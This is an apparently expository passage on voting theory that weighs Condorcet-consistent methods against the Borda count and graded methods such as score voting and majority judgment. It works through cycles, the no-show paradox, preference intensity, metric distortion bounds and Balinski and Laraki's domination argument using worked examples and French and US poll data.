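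Ingham (2013) raises a similar difficulty for the idea that a government should follow the majority on each pair of policies because it owes every citizen's opinion equal weight. In a cycle, that reasoning rules out every policy. The majorities in a cycle can be very large. Suppose five voters rank five options in the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Whichever option wins, four of the five voters prefer the same other option to it.

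How much this matters depends on how common such electorates are. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of only two American elections without a Condorcet winner, out of more than 300 with ranking ballots and at least three candidates. Small groups lack a Condorcet winner more often. Ding and colleagues report that 6,050 of 22,477 polls on one website had none, because of ties or cycles. Those polls had on average 27 voters and 10 candidates.

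One explanation for the rarity of cycles in public elections is that candidates stand on a line from left to right and voters like them less the further away they are. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the voter in the middle then beats every other candidate. Dasgupta and Maskin appeal to such patterns in defending majority rule. Balinski and Laraki object that real ballots don't fit them. In a trial of approval voting during the French presidential election of 2002, voters faced 16 candidates. If all the voters had seen the candidates along the same line, each honest ballot would have approved a run of neighbouring candidates, or nobody, which allows at most 137 different ballots. The 2,587 participants cast 813 different ones. This counts against the explanation, but a Condorcet winner can exist without such a line, and the American figures don't depend on one.

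### The weakest extension of majority rule

Felsenthal recommends Condorcet-consistent methods mainly because the Condorcet winner criterion is the "weakest extension" of majority rule to three or more candidates. It is weak in that it applies only when one candidate beats each of the others by a majority, and otherwise leaves a method free to elect anyone. Someone who accepts majority rule for two candidates would seem to give up very little by accepting the criterion.

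The Condorcet winner criterion is not strictly the weakest extension of two-candidate majority rule, however, because one could require only that a candidate win if more than half the voters rank him or her first. With two candidates, that requirement is majority rule. The Condorcet loser criterion is another extension, since with two candidates and no tie the Condorcet loser is whoever has fewer votes. The Borda count satisfies it but fails the Condorcet winner criterion. So a person can accept majority rule for two candidates, refuse ever to elect a Condorcet loser, and still deny that a Condorcet winner must always win.

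These positions differ on whether voters' opinions of a third candidate may affect the choice between the first two. The Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago lists among the principles behind Condorcet voting that voters' feelings about C should not matter if the serious choice is between A and B. It also lists the principle that the majority's choice should prevail and the value of compromise between two extremes.

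No method that reduces to majority rule for two candidates can always follow the principle that a loser's withdrawal should not change the winner. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the method elects A, then C would win if B withdrew. If it elects B or C instead, the withdrawal of one of the losers would also change the winner. A Condorcet-consistent method does at least keep electing the Condorcet winner when other candidates withdraw. Maskin regards the strict form of the principle, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous, as unjustifiably stringent because it prevents a method from responding to the intensity of preferences.

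### Removing the cycles

Condorcet used his 81-voter example against Borda, but others have since used it to defend Borda. Saari (1999) calls the Condorcet winner a "seriously flawed" standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Saari's argument as the most persuasive one against always electing that candidate.

Donald Saari, a mathematician, reasons from ballots that cancel out. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, we can pair off 40 from each side, and the five who are left over decide for Sally. With three candidates, Saari cancels a ranking against its exact reverse. He also cancels groups of three such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In such a group each candidate is first once, second once and last once, so he concludes that none has an advantage. Condorcet's electorate contains ten groups of this kind and one that runs in the opposite direction:

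| Ranking | All voters | Ten cycles | One opposite cycle | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 10 | – | 20 |
| A, C, B | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| B, A, C | 29 | – | 1 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| C, B, A | 1 | – | 1 | – |

The remaining 48 voters all put C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. A's majority among the 81 comes entirely from the cancelled ballots, which favour A over B by 21 to 12. The cancellation doesn't change the Borda winner, because each candidate loses 33 points and B stays 8 ahead. A Condorcet-consistent method must elect A with all 81 voters but B with the 48, so it cannot treat the cycles as ties.

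Risse replies that the cycles are ties only for someone who already thinks in terms of candidates' positions in the rankings. Removing a ranking and its reverse takes one vote from each side of every pair. Removing A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B takes two votes from "A over B" and only one from "B over A", and does the same to B against C and C against A. For someone who wants to know how voters compare A with B, this discards evidence. Risse also finds it unclear why fairness between candidates should determine which voters one may remove without changing what the group wants.

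In *Which is better* (2006), Saari points out that the Borda count uses these comparisons too, since it adds up the pairwise votes. In the ten cycles, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by ten votes. Each candidate wins one contest and loses the other by the same margin, so the three totals are equal. Both sides can therefore start from the same pairwise votes, but they disagree about whether a deficit against C may offset a lead over B.

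If C withdraws, nothing is left to offset, so A beats B by 41 to 40, and the Borda count also elects A. C's presence therefore changes the Borda winner from A to B, although A beats C by 60 to 21, which makes C a spoiler in Holliday and Pacuit's sense. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, would not have been troubled by this. He saw the number of candidates a voter places between two others as a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, so he expected an extra candidate to affect the result. He wrote that anyone who calls this a fatal defect is in effect assuming that majority preferences should decide.

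Risse concludes that both methods are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other. Saari complains that Risse gives "reasonable" too little substance. However, Risse's reply to the cancellation argument seems right. The argument shows that the Condorcet winner criterion conflicts with treating cycles as ties, but it doesn't independently establish that cycles are ties.

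A related argument avoids that assumption. It requires only that a candidate who wins in each of two districts should also win when they are combined:

| District | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 2 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 2 | B, A, C |

In district 2, B is the Condorcet winner. If B wins or ties for first in district 1, B should win overall. But in the combined electorate A beats both B and C by five to four, so a Condorcet-consistent method must elect A. The ballots in district 1 are symmetric among the three candidates, so if A or C wins district 1 instead, relabelling the candidates in district 2 produces the same conflict. Every Condorcet-consistent method therefore fails this requirement for some pair of districts.

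A defender of Condorcet can answer that B's victory in district 1 was not clear. A beat B there four to two, and B could win only because the majorities formed a cycle. When the districts merge, those votes count again and outweigh B's one-vote lead in district 2. This explains the reversal, but it is still a drawback, and the Borda count avoids it because points from the two districts add up.

### When staying at home pays

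Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every Condorcet-consistent method sometimes gives a voter a better result if they stay home than if they vote honestly. Theorists call this the no-show paradox. The original theorem assumes at least 25 voters, according to *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016).

Some Condorcet-consistent methods have the problem with only three candidates. Take successive elimination, with a vote between a and b first and then one between the winner and c. The following electorate fits an example by Moulin that Holliday and Pacuit describe:

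| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |

In the first round a beats b by three to two, and c then beats a by three to two. If two more voters take part, both with the ranking c, b, a, then b beats a by four to three and then beats c by four to three. Because these two people voted, their favourite, c, loses.

This cannot happen under the Borda count, because an extra ballot always gives more points to the candidate it ranks higher. In Felsenthal's table, plurality, approval voting and score voting also avoid the paradox, while instant runoff, Coombs and majority judgment do not. So supporters of the Borda count can cite Moulin's theorem as evidence of a real advantage, but supporters of instant runoff cannot.

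One way defenders of Condorcet methods can limit the damage is to choose the method carefully. Under minimax, an additional voter never harms the candidate they rank first, because the new ballot reduces that candidate's worst defeat by one vote and no rival's worst defeat can shrink by more. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) finds that refinements of minimax do particularly well against such paradoxes when there are exactly three candidates. Split Cycle, devised by Holliday and Pacuit, discards the narrowest victory in every cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. With any number of candidates, an additional voter cannot make their first choice lose or their last choice win. Voting may still give them a worse result among the candidates in between, as Moulin's theorem implies.

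The other defence is that the paradox can occur only when there is no Condorcet winner either before or after the voter joins. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner before a voter arrives, and the voter prefers x to y. The new ballot adds a vote for x against y, so x still beats y, and y cannot be the Condorcet winner afterwards. So if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after, the voter loses nothing by taking part. Felsenthal likewise considers a paradox more tolerable when it can occur only when there is a cycle.

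Holliday's proposal for American elections relies on the rarity of such electorates. Alaska sends four candidates to its general election, and Holliday would elect the one with the most head-to-head wins. If several candidates tie for the most wins, the one with the smallest loss wins the election. Four candidates have only six contests, so at least one candidate must have no more than one loss. He offers the rule partly to answer the complaint that Condorcet methods are too complicated for politics, because it is simple enough to explain to voters. Moulin's theorem applies with four candidates, so under this rule too a voter must sometimes get a better result by staying at home. This can happen only when the voter's ballot creates or removes a Condorcet winner, or when there is no Condorcet winner with or without that ballot.

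## What pairwise majorities leave out

Borda's defenders and Condorcet's disagree about how to count rankings, but someone who wants voters to give grades can object to both.

### Stretching the grades

A pairwise contest depends only on which candidate each voter grades higher. Suppose we replace each voter's grade u(x) for every candidate x with f(u(x)), where f is any strictly increasing function and can differ between voters. Each voter's grades stay in the same order, since f(u(x)) is greater than f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). Every voter therefore still counts for the same candidate in every pair, so every majority keeps its size, and the Condorcet winner and Condorcet loser stay the same.

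In the following example, five voters grade A, B and C from 0 to 10. The table gives three versions of their grades, always in the order A, B, C.

| Voter | Ranking | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 10, 4, 1 | 10, 8, 1 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 8, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 7, 8, 1 | 2, 9, 1 | 5, 6, 4 |
| 4 | B, C, A | 5, 7, 6 | 0, 10, 3 | 0, 10, 9 |
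| 5 | C, A, B | 6, 2, 7 | 2, 1, 5 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Average grade | | 7.4, 4.8, 3.0 | 4.6, 7.2, 2.6 | 3.6, 5.2, 6.2 |
| Grades of 2 or lower | | 0, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

In all three versions, A beats both B and C by three to two, and B beats C by four to one, so A is always the Condorcet winner and C the Condorcet loser. In version 1, A also has the best average, and nobody grades A below 5. In version 2, B has the best average, and three of the five voters grade A 2 or lower. In version 3, C has the best average and is the only candidate nobody grades 2 or lower. A Condorcet-consistent method has to elect A every time. The Borda count also gives the same result in all three versions, a tie between A and B at six points each.

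Pairwise majorities also omit some of the information in a ranking. If one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, their votes cancel out in every pair. The same happens with A, C, B and B, C, A. Both cases therefore have the same effect on the pairwise majorities, even though both voters put B second in the first case and C second in the other.

If voters approve of every candidate above some line of their own, a Condorcet winner can trail a rival in approvals only by less than half the electorate. A voter who approves of the rival but not of the Condorcet winner must prefer the rival, and fewer than half the voters do. This is in line with a bound in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019). The gap can still be close to half. If 49 of 100 voters approve only of the rival and the other 51 approve of nobody but slightly prefer the Condorcet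 winner, the rival has 49 approvals and the Condorcet winner has none.

### An apathetic majority and a passionate minority

The American political scientist Robert Dahl raised the problem of intensity in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), asking whether majority rule still makes sense if the minority wants its alternative much more passionately than the majority wants the other. James Madison had wanted a constitution that would keep majorities from invading the natural rights of minorities. Dahl suggested that a modern Madison might also want to keep a majority that hardly cares from imposing its policy on a minority that cares a lot. He proposed no voting rule that would do this, and he doubted that constitutional or procedural rules could solve the problem.

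Balinski and Laraki illustrate the problem with a poll from the 2012 French presidential election, in which voters graded the candidates on a seven-step scale from Outstanding to To Reject. They kept the number of voters who gave each grade to François Hollande and to Nicolas Sarkozy, but made up their own pairing of the two candidates' grades. In this pairing, Sarkozy easily wins the majority vote because 59.57% of voters prefer him, though only by one or two steps. Another 26.19% prefer Hollande, nearly all of them by three to six steps, and the rest reject both. In the real election, Hollande won with 51.6%. Because the pairing is hypothetical, the example shows only that a mild majority can outvote a strong minority with realistic grades.

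Even a real case of this kind would not settle what should happen. A supporter of majority rule can argue that each citizen is entitled to one vote, however strongly they feel, and that a minority may be passionate about something unjust. Dahl's question still needs an answer when nobody's rights are at stake and the only difference is how much people care. But saying that the minority cares more requires comparing the feelings of different people.

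### What the grades have in common

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies information about people's welfare by asking which changes to the numbers would lose nothing. The same test works for grades:

| What voters share | Changes that lose nothing | A count that needs no more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each voter's own order | Stretch each voter's grades in a different way | Pairwise majorities, Borda count |
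| A line between acceptable and unacceptable | The same, but no grade may cross the line | Number of approvals |
| Levels: one voter's 7 is above another's 6 | Stretch all voters' grades in the same way | Median grade |
| Gaps: one voter's two points equal another's two points | Multiply all grades by the same positive number, then add a different amount for each voter | Total or average grade |

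Comparable levels and comparable gaps are different assumptions, and neither implies the other. Take the five-voter electorate from the beginning, in which score voting elected A and majority judgment elected B. Suppose every 10 becomes an 8.2 and every 9 an 8.1. This preserves the order of the grades, and B still has the highest median. But A's total falls from 33 to 30.3, so C now has the highest total, with 31.

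If voter 5 instead lowers all three of her original grades by 5, from 5, 7 and 8 to 0, 2 and 3, the gaps between them stay the same. Each candidate loses five points, so A still has the highest total. But B's median drops from 7 to 2, and C wins under majority judgment with a median of 6.

A voter's grades might also let us compare the gaps she sees between candidates with one another, but not with anyone else's. For example, they could show that she puts B much closer to A than to C. But this isn't enough to answer Dahl, because we still couldn't tell whether her largest gap is bigger than another voter's smallest.

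Letting voters show how large the gaps between candidates are isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method that uses only voters' orders can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair without regard to other candidates, and avoid giving one person all the power. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the result still holds when a method also uses the gaps between each voter's grades, if those gaps can't be compared across voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a method becomes possible if either levels or gaps can be compared across voters, or if all voters share a zero point. The case for using grades therefore depends more on whether different voters mean the same thing by a grade than on how finely each voter can grade.

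### Reading intensity off a long ranking

Dummett took the number of candidates between x and y on a ballot as a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin makes this inference precise. In his version, an observer knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z, so every assignment of a voter's three values (high, middle and low) to the three candidates is equally likely. If z is between x and y, the gap between x and y is high minus low. If z is below both, the gap is high minus middle, and if z is above both, it is middle minus low. The last two gaps are smaller than the first, so the expected gap is largest when z is in between.

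According to Maskin, the observer can infer nothing more without knowing how the values are distributed. For example, she cannot tell whether x and y are further apart when z is above both or when z is below both. So the inference alone doesn't justify Borda's equal spacing. Maskin derives the Borda count by requiring that the result between x and y depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates she puts between them, and then adding other conditions. Gendler (2024) reports in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that with three candidates this requirement also allows methods quite unlike Borda's, but that it no longer does once there are four.

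The assumption that the observer can't distinguish the candidates is reasonable when she is choosing a voting method for future elections whose candidates are unknown. It's much less reasonable once the candidates are known. In one of Maskin's examples, 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. Under the Borda count, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x has 245 points for every 100 voters and y has 210. If the first group moves z to last place, y wins with 255 points to 245. Maskin treats the move as possible evidence that the group sees a smaller difference between x and y than before. But suppose these voters moved z because they had just learned that z took bribes. The Borda winner would still change from x to y, even though the voters' opinions of x and y had stayed the same.

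The inference is weaker still when it compares different voters. Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* gives an example in which two voters rank the candidates y, z, w, x and z, y, w, x, while a third ranks them x, y, z, w. Two of the three prefer w to x, but x gets three Borda points and w gets two, because the third voter puts two candidates between them. The third voter's grades might be 10, 9, 8 and 7, with x only three grades above w, while the other two might give w an 8 and x a 0. The majority would then also have the stronger preferences, but the Borda count treats the third voter's preference as stronger.

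Nitzan and Nitzan then weigh the harm of overriding majorities against the harm of ignoring intensity. They conclude that plurality does better than majority rule, which does better than the Borda count. Because they measure intensity by the points that the Borda count or plurality awards, the comparison can't show whether those points match how strongly voters feel.

With only two candidates, voters cannot rank anyone between them, so the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule. It therefore does not solve Dahl's problem in its original form.

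### How much can be lost

If grades are comparable and a higher total is better, the loss can be measured. The usual measure is distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. It is the best candidate's total divided by the winner's total, in the worst case that the ballots allow.

If grades can be any numbers from 0 upwards, electing the Condorcet winner has unbounded distortion. Suppose 51 voters give A a positive grade e and B a 0, while 49 give A a 0 and B a 1. A is the Condorcet winner with a total of 51e, against 49 for B, and e can be arbitrarily small. A scale with fixed steps bounds the distortion. If grades are whole numbers from 0 to 10, each of A's supporters must grade A at least one point above B, and nobody can grade B more than ten points above A. Since A has more supporters than B, A's total is always more than a tenth of B's.

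One might require each voter's values to add up to 1, so that voters can't gain influence by using larger numbers. With two candidates, this limits how much value a majority vote can lose. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, describe an election in which half the voters value both candidates at about 1/2 but slightly prefer a, while the other half value b at 1 and a at 0. Choosing a then yields a third of the total value that b would, and the loss cannot be greater than that.

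The limit disappears with more candidates. In one example, 300 voters split into three groups of 100, which value X, Y and Z respectively at 0.98. Every voter values A at 0.02 and the other two candidates at 0. A is the Condorcet winner, beating X, Y and Z by 200 to 100 each, yet A's total is 6 and each rival's is 98. A is a compromise in the sense that everybody ranks A second, but each voter gets only 0.02 from A's election. Replacing 0.02 with a smaller positive number makes the loss as large as we like.

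Plurality cannot do this badly under the same restriction. With m candidates, the plurality winner is ranked first on at least 1/m of the ballots, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to the voter, so the winner's total is at least 1/m² of the number of voters. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, find it odd that plurality, which is vulnerable to spoilers, has a better guarantee than the Borda count or Copeland's method, which is Condorcet-consistent. They trace the result to the assumption that voters always rank candidates according to their preferences, even when those preferences are tiny.

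In their alternative model, values lie between 0 and 1. A voter who values A more than B by d ranks A above B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more reliable rankings. In a very large electorate, the distortion of both Copeland's method and the Borda count is at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), however many candidates there are. For β = 5, this bound is about 5.1.

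The reason is that nearly indifferent voters split almost evenly. Suppose 51% of voters value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 5, about 51% of the first group rank A first, but fewer than 1% of the second group do. B gets about 74% of the vote, so the passionate minority decides the election. Whether people with slight preferences vote this erratically is an empirical question. A voter who cares little may still vote for the same party every time, in which case the apathetic majority doesn't split.

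### When dissatisfaction is distance

Another way to limit the loss is to assume that voters and candidates are points in a space, and that a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is the distance between them. The space might be a map, for a vote on where to build a clinic, or a range of political positions. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) studied voting methods under this assumption in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. The assumption restricts how strong the preferences behind the rankings can be, because going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. It doesn't rule out any set of rankings, since every set fits some arrangement of points.

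Under this assumption, a Condorcet winner's total distance from the voters is at most three times any rival's. *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters 2026) gives a short proof. Let w be the Condorcet winner, x any rival and D the distance between them, and suppose s of the n voters prefer w to x.

1. Each of these s voters is at least as close to w as to x. Since w and x are D apart, each must be at least D/2 away from x.
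2. So the total distance to x, written T(x), is at least sD/2, which means that D is at most 2T(x)/s.
3. The s voters are no further from w than from x, and each of the other n − s voters is at most D further from w than from x. So T(w) is at most T(x) + (n − s)D.
4. Putting in the limit on D from step 2, T(w) is at most (2n/s − 1) × T(x).

Since s is more than half of n, the factor is less than 3. It shrinks as the majorities grow. A candidate who beats every rival by two to one has a total at most twice the smallest.

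The factor can be arbitrarily close to 3. Suppose x and w are two kilometres apart on a straight road. Of 101 voters, 50 live at x and 51 live just past the midpoint, on w's side, so the majority prefers w. The total distance to w is about 50 × 2 + 51 × 1 = 151 kilometres, and the total to x is about 51, a ratio of 2.96. With more voters and the same one-vote majority, the ratio approaches 3. It equals 3 if the vote is tied and the second group lives exactly at the midpoint. This is Dahl's problem again, since 51 voters hardly care which option wins and 50 care as much as the distance allows. The loss is limited because the nearly indifferent voters live about a kilometre from x, so x isn't a very good choice for them either.

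With more sites, the ratio can approach 3 even when every voter lives at their favourite site. Suppose 48 people live in a town and 52 live on separate farms. Each farm has a one-kilometre road to the town and a very slightly shorter one to an empty crossroads, and there are no other roads. The clinic could go in the town, at the crossroads or on any farm. The crossroads beats the town by 52 to 48. It also beats each farm by 51 to 49, since people on the other 51 farms would travel about two kilometres to that farm but only about one to the crossroads. So the crossroads is the Condorcet winner, although its total travel distance is about 148 kilometres, against 52 for the town.

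The rankings alone show that 48 people put the town first and that no other site is the first choice of more than one person. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020) devised a method that uses first places and has a better guarantee when voters are close to their favourites. For electorates in general, the method guarantees a factor of 3 even without a Condorcet winner.

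No method that reads only rankings and names one winner can guarantee less than 3. If half the voters prefer x and half prefer w, the method has to pick one of them, and the voters who prefer the other may be the ones who care. Methods that see less than the full rankings have weaker guarantees, and methods that may draw the winner at random have stronger ones:

| What the method sees | Best factor, one fixed winner | Best factor, random draw allowed |
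|---|---|---|
| Who wins each pair | 5 | 4 |
| Share of votes in each pair | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Full rankings | 3 | Between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

*Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) gives the figures for methods that use only the winner of each pair, and reports that Copeland's method achieves the factor of 5. In *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, Lin and Wang (2026) narrowed the range for methods that use vote shares. They built 17-candidate electorates with identical pairwise shares but different rankings and distances, so any candidate a method picks is a bad choice in at least one of them. The factors above 3 matter only when there is no Condorcet winner, because a method can elect a Condorcet winner when one exists and stay below 3.

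With a random draw, the factor measures the expected total distance. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, found the method that guarantees 2.1248. They also proved that knowing how often each candidate is the favourite in each group of three lowers the best factor from 3 to 7/3, so pairwise shares omit useful information.

Guarantees of this kind describe only the worst case, so they can be a poor guide. On the straight road, tossing a coin between x and w has an expected factor of about 2 in the worst case, which is better than following the majority, but few people would replace a vote between two sites with a coin toss for that reason. The factor of 3 also assumes that one voter's kilometre equals another's. That is natural for a clinic, but in politics it means assuming that gaps are comparable between voters, as adding up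 grades also does.

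## The argument from graded ballots

Pairwise majorities ignore how far apart a voter grades two candidates. Someone who thinks the distance matters can argue that a method which counts grades does nothing wrong merely by rejecting a Condorcet winner. The argument has five premises:

1. Both Condorcet criteria depend only on the order in which each voter places two candidates.
2. Grades contain more information than that order.
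3. A method should use the relevant information on its ballots.
4. Grades are comparable, so a grade or a gap means the same whichever voter gives it.
5. Voters report their grades sincerely.

If all five hold, a graded method can have a good reason to elect someone other than the Condorcet winner, so rejecting that candidate is not by itself a fault. The same reasoning applies to electing a Condorcet loser. A graded method can still choose badly for other reasons.

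The first two premises follow from how the ballots and criteria work. The third is a claim about what a vote is for, and the last two are claims about voters. Rolland and colleagues defend roughly this conclusion, arguing that both Condorcet paradoxes lose much of their force when voters give grades, because the grades can justify electing a candidate whom the one-to-one majorities alone would rule out. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, go further and call majority judgment's lack of Condorcet-consistency "a good property".

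### Three voters, two candidates

Rolland and colleagues illustrate their claim with three voters who grade two candidates from 0 to 10:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| y | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 7 |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer x, so x beats y by two votes to one. With only two candidates, x is therefore the Condorcet winner and y the Condorcet loser, and a method that elects y fails both criteria. Score voting and majority judgment both elect y. Rolland and colleagues consider y a good compromise because voters 1 and 2 find y almost as acceptable as x, while voter 3 strongly rejects x.

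The results under score voting and majority judgment depend on how much voter 3 likes y. Suppose she still gives x a 1 but gives y less than 10. Majority rule elects x whatever grade she gives y. Score voting elects y if that grade is at least 4, and majority judgment does if it is at least 6. At exactly 6 the medians are equal, and majority judgment's tie-break favours y because y's other two grades, 7 and 5, are closer together than x's 8 and 1. If she gives y only a 2, score voting and majority judgment both elect x too.

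The example also depends on the premises about comparability and sincerity. Voter 3 may give a 10 to whichever candidate she prefers and a 1 to the other, however small the difference seems to her. Her ballot would then contain no more information than a ranking, and the two-to-one majority might be the better guide.

### Domination

Another reason to elect y does not require adding grades together. Sorted from high to low, y's grades are 10, 7 and 5, and x's are 8, 6 and 1. Each of y's grades is higher than x's grade in the same position. Balinski and Laraki say that one candidate's grades dominate another's if, when compared this way, they are never lower and are higher in at least one position. Equivalently, the dominating candidate has at least as many passes as the other whichever grade we take as the pass mark, and more passes for at least one pass mark.

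They call it the domination paradox when majority rule elects one candidate although another's grades dominate, as happens here. They think any reasonable method should respect domination. The idea is attractive partly because it works for grades in words. The candidate whose grades dominate has the higher average whatever points we assign to Excellent, Good and Poor, as long as a better grade gets more points.

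Domination also gives a partial answer to Dahl's question about passionate minorities. In a case that Balinski and Laraki analyse, the scale has only the grades 2, 1 and 0. Some voters give A a 2 and B a 1, others give A a 1 and B a 0, and the rest give A a 0 and B a 2. The first two groups prefer A by one step, and the third prefers B by two. The percentages below are illustrative:

| A 2, B 1 | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 2 | Majority | Whose grades dominate |
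|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | A, 60 to 40 | B's |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | A, 80 to 20 | A's |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | A, 70 to 30 | Neither |

B's grades dominate when the passionate group is larger than each of the other two, which requires more than a third of the voters. If it is smaller than each of them, A's grades dominate, so a small minority cannot win just by feeling strongly. Dahl never specified how large the minority should have to be, and Balinski and Laraki consider this a gap in his account. In the third row, neither candidate's grades dominate, because A gets more top grades than B but also more bottom grades.

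### Hollande and Sarkozy

Balinski and Laraki's main example uses the French poll described earlier, which the think tank Terra Nova sponsored in April 2012, shortly before the first round of the presidential election. Of the 993 participants' ballots, they used 737 whose first-choice votes closely matched the national result. The grades of the two leading candidates were as follows:

| Grade | Hollande | Sarkozy | Hollande, this grade or better | Sarkozy, this grade or better |
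|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 12.48% | 9.63% | 12.48% | 9.63% |
| Excellent | 16.15% | 12.35% | 28.63% | 21.98% |
| Very Good | 16.42% | 16.28% | 45.05% | 38.26% |
| Good | 11.67% | 10.99% | 56.72% | 49.25% |
| Fair | 14.79% | 11.13% | 71.51% | 60.38% |
| Poor | 14.25% | 7.87% | 85.76% | 68.25% |
| To Reject | 14.24% | 31.75% | 100% | 100% |

Hollande is ahead at every pass mark, so his grades dominate Sarkozy's. But the table does not show which pair of grades each voter gave the two candidates. Balinski and Laraki constructed a set of ballots that fits every figure in the table, though it is not how people actually voted. In that set, 59.57% of the voters prefer Sarkozy.

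They also print the pairs of grades that the participants really gave, and adding these up produces a different picture:

| | Constructed pairing | Actual ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkozy graded higher | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Hollande graded higher | 26.2% | 47.3% |
| Same grade | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Share of Sarkozy's supporters who put him at least three steps ahead | 0% | 60% |
| Share of Hollande's supporters who put him at least three steps ahead | 88% | 75% |

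So majority rule and domination both favour Hollande on the actual ballots. Most of Sarkozy's supporters also saw a large difference between the two men. The actual pairs of grades therefore do not support Balinski and Laraki when they treat Hollande's narrow victory in the real election as a sign that majority rule could easily have gone wrong. If a few more voters had switched to Sarkozy, he would have won with supporters who cared nearly as much as Hollande's.

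De Swart's *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair* retells a similar example about the United States. In March 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 1,787 voters what kind of president each candidate would make, and Hillary Clinton's grades dominated Donald Trump's. For instance, 53% thought she would be at least average, against 38% for him. Balinski and Laraki again constructed a pairing in which 53% of voters prefer Trump by one step and 31% prefer Clinton, mostly by more. De Swart uses this to explain how Trump could win. But a mild majority did not overrule a strong minority that November, because Clinton received more votes than Trump nationwide and lost in the Electoral College.

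Neither example is a real election in which the domination paradox occurred.

It is also less obvious than Balinski and Laraki suggest that the dominating candidate should always win. Suppose ten voters grade A and B from 0 to 10. Nine of them put B one point above A. The first gives B a 9 and A an 8, the next gives B an 8 and A a 7, and so on down to a 1 and a 0. The tenth gives A a 10 and B a 0. The sorted grades are identical except at the top, where A has a 10 and B has a 9. A's grades therefore dominate B's, but nine of the ten voters prefer B. With more voters and a finer scale, the share who prefer B can be as close to 100% as we like.

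The case for A rests on the tenth voter's 10 being higher than the first voter's 9. This is convincing only if a 10 from one person means more than a 9 from another. When every voter grades A above B, A's grades also dominate B's, but the case for A then needs no comparison between voters. Domination extends that uncontroversial case to elections where voters disagree, and the extension depends on the premise that grades are comparable between voters.

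### Why the grade distribution is all that counts

Score voting and majority judgment both respect domination. Balinski and Laraki prove that every graded method does so if it meets certain conditions. They start from the conditions of May's theorem, which singles out majority rule for two candidates, and replace the voter's preference with grades. The method must rank any number of candidates, whatever grades the voters give, and satisfy the following:

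- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if two candidates trade all their grades, they trade places in the ranking.
- Monotonicity: if A is level with B or ahead of B, and a voter raises A's grade, A is then strictly ahead.
- Completeness: of any two candidates, the method puts one ahead or declares a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least level with B, and B is at least level with C, then A is at least level with C.
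- Independence of other candidates: the order of A and B stays the same when someone else joins or withdraws.

Under any such method, the ranking depends only on the candidates' grade distributions, meaning how many voters gave each candidate each grade. It doesn't matter which voters gave which grades. Infinitely many methods qualify, including majority judgment and score voting with any point scale that gives higher grades more points.

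The proof works by swapping grades between voters. In the following table, A and B have the same three grades, but from different voters. M is a candidate added for the proof, who has A's grades with those of voters 1 and 2 swapped.

| Voter | A | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

1. By independence, we can look at A and M alone. Suppose the method puts A ahead of M, and let voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots. By anonymity, A must stay ahead. But A now has the grades that M had, and M has those that A had, so by neutrality M must be ahead. This is a contradiction. The method can't put M ahead of A either, for the same reason, so by completeness the two tie.
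2. If voters 1 and 3 swap their grades for M, the result is B's list of grades. So M and B also tie.
3. By transitivity, A and B tie, and by independence they still tie when M is not standing.

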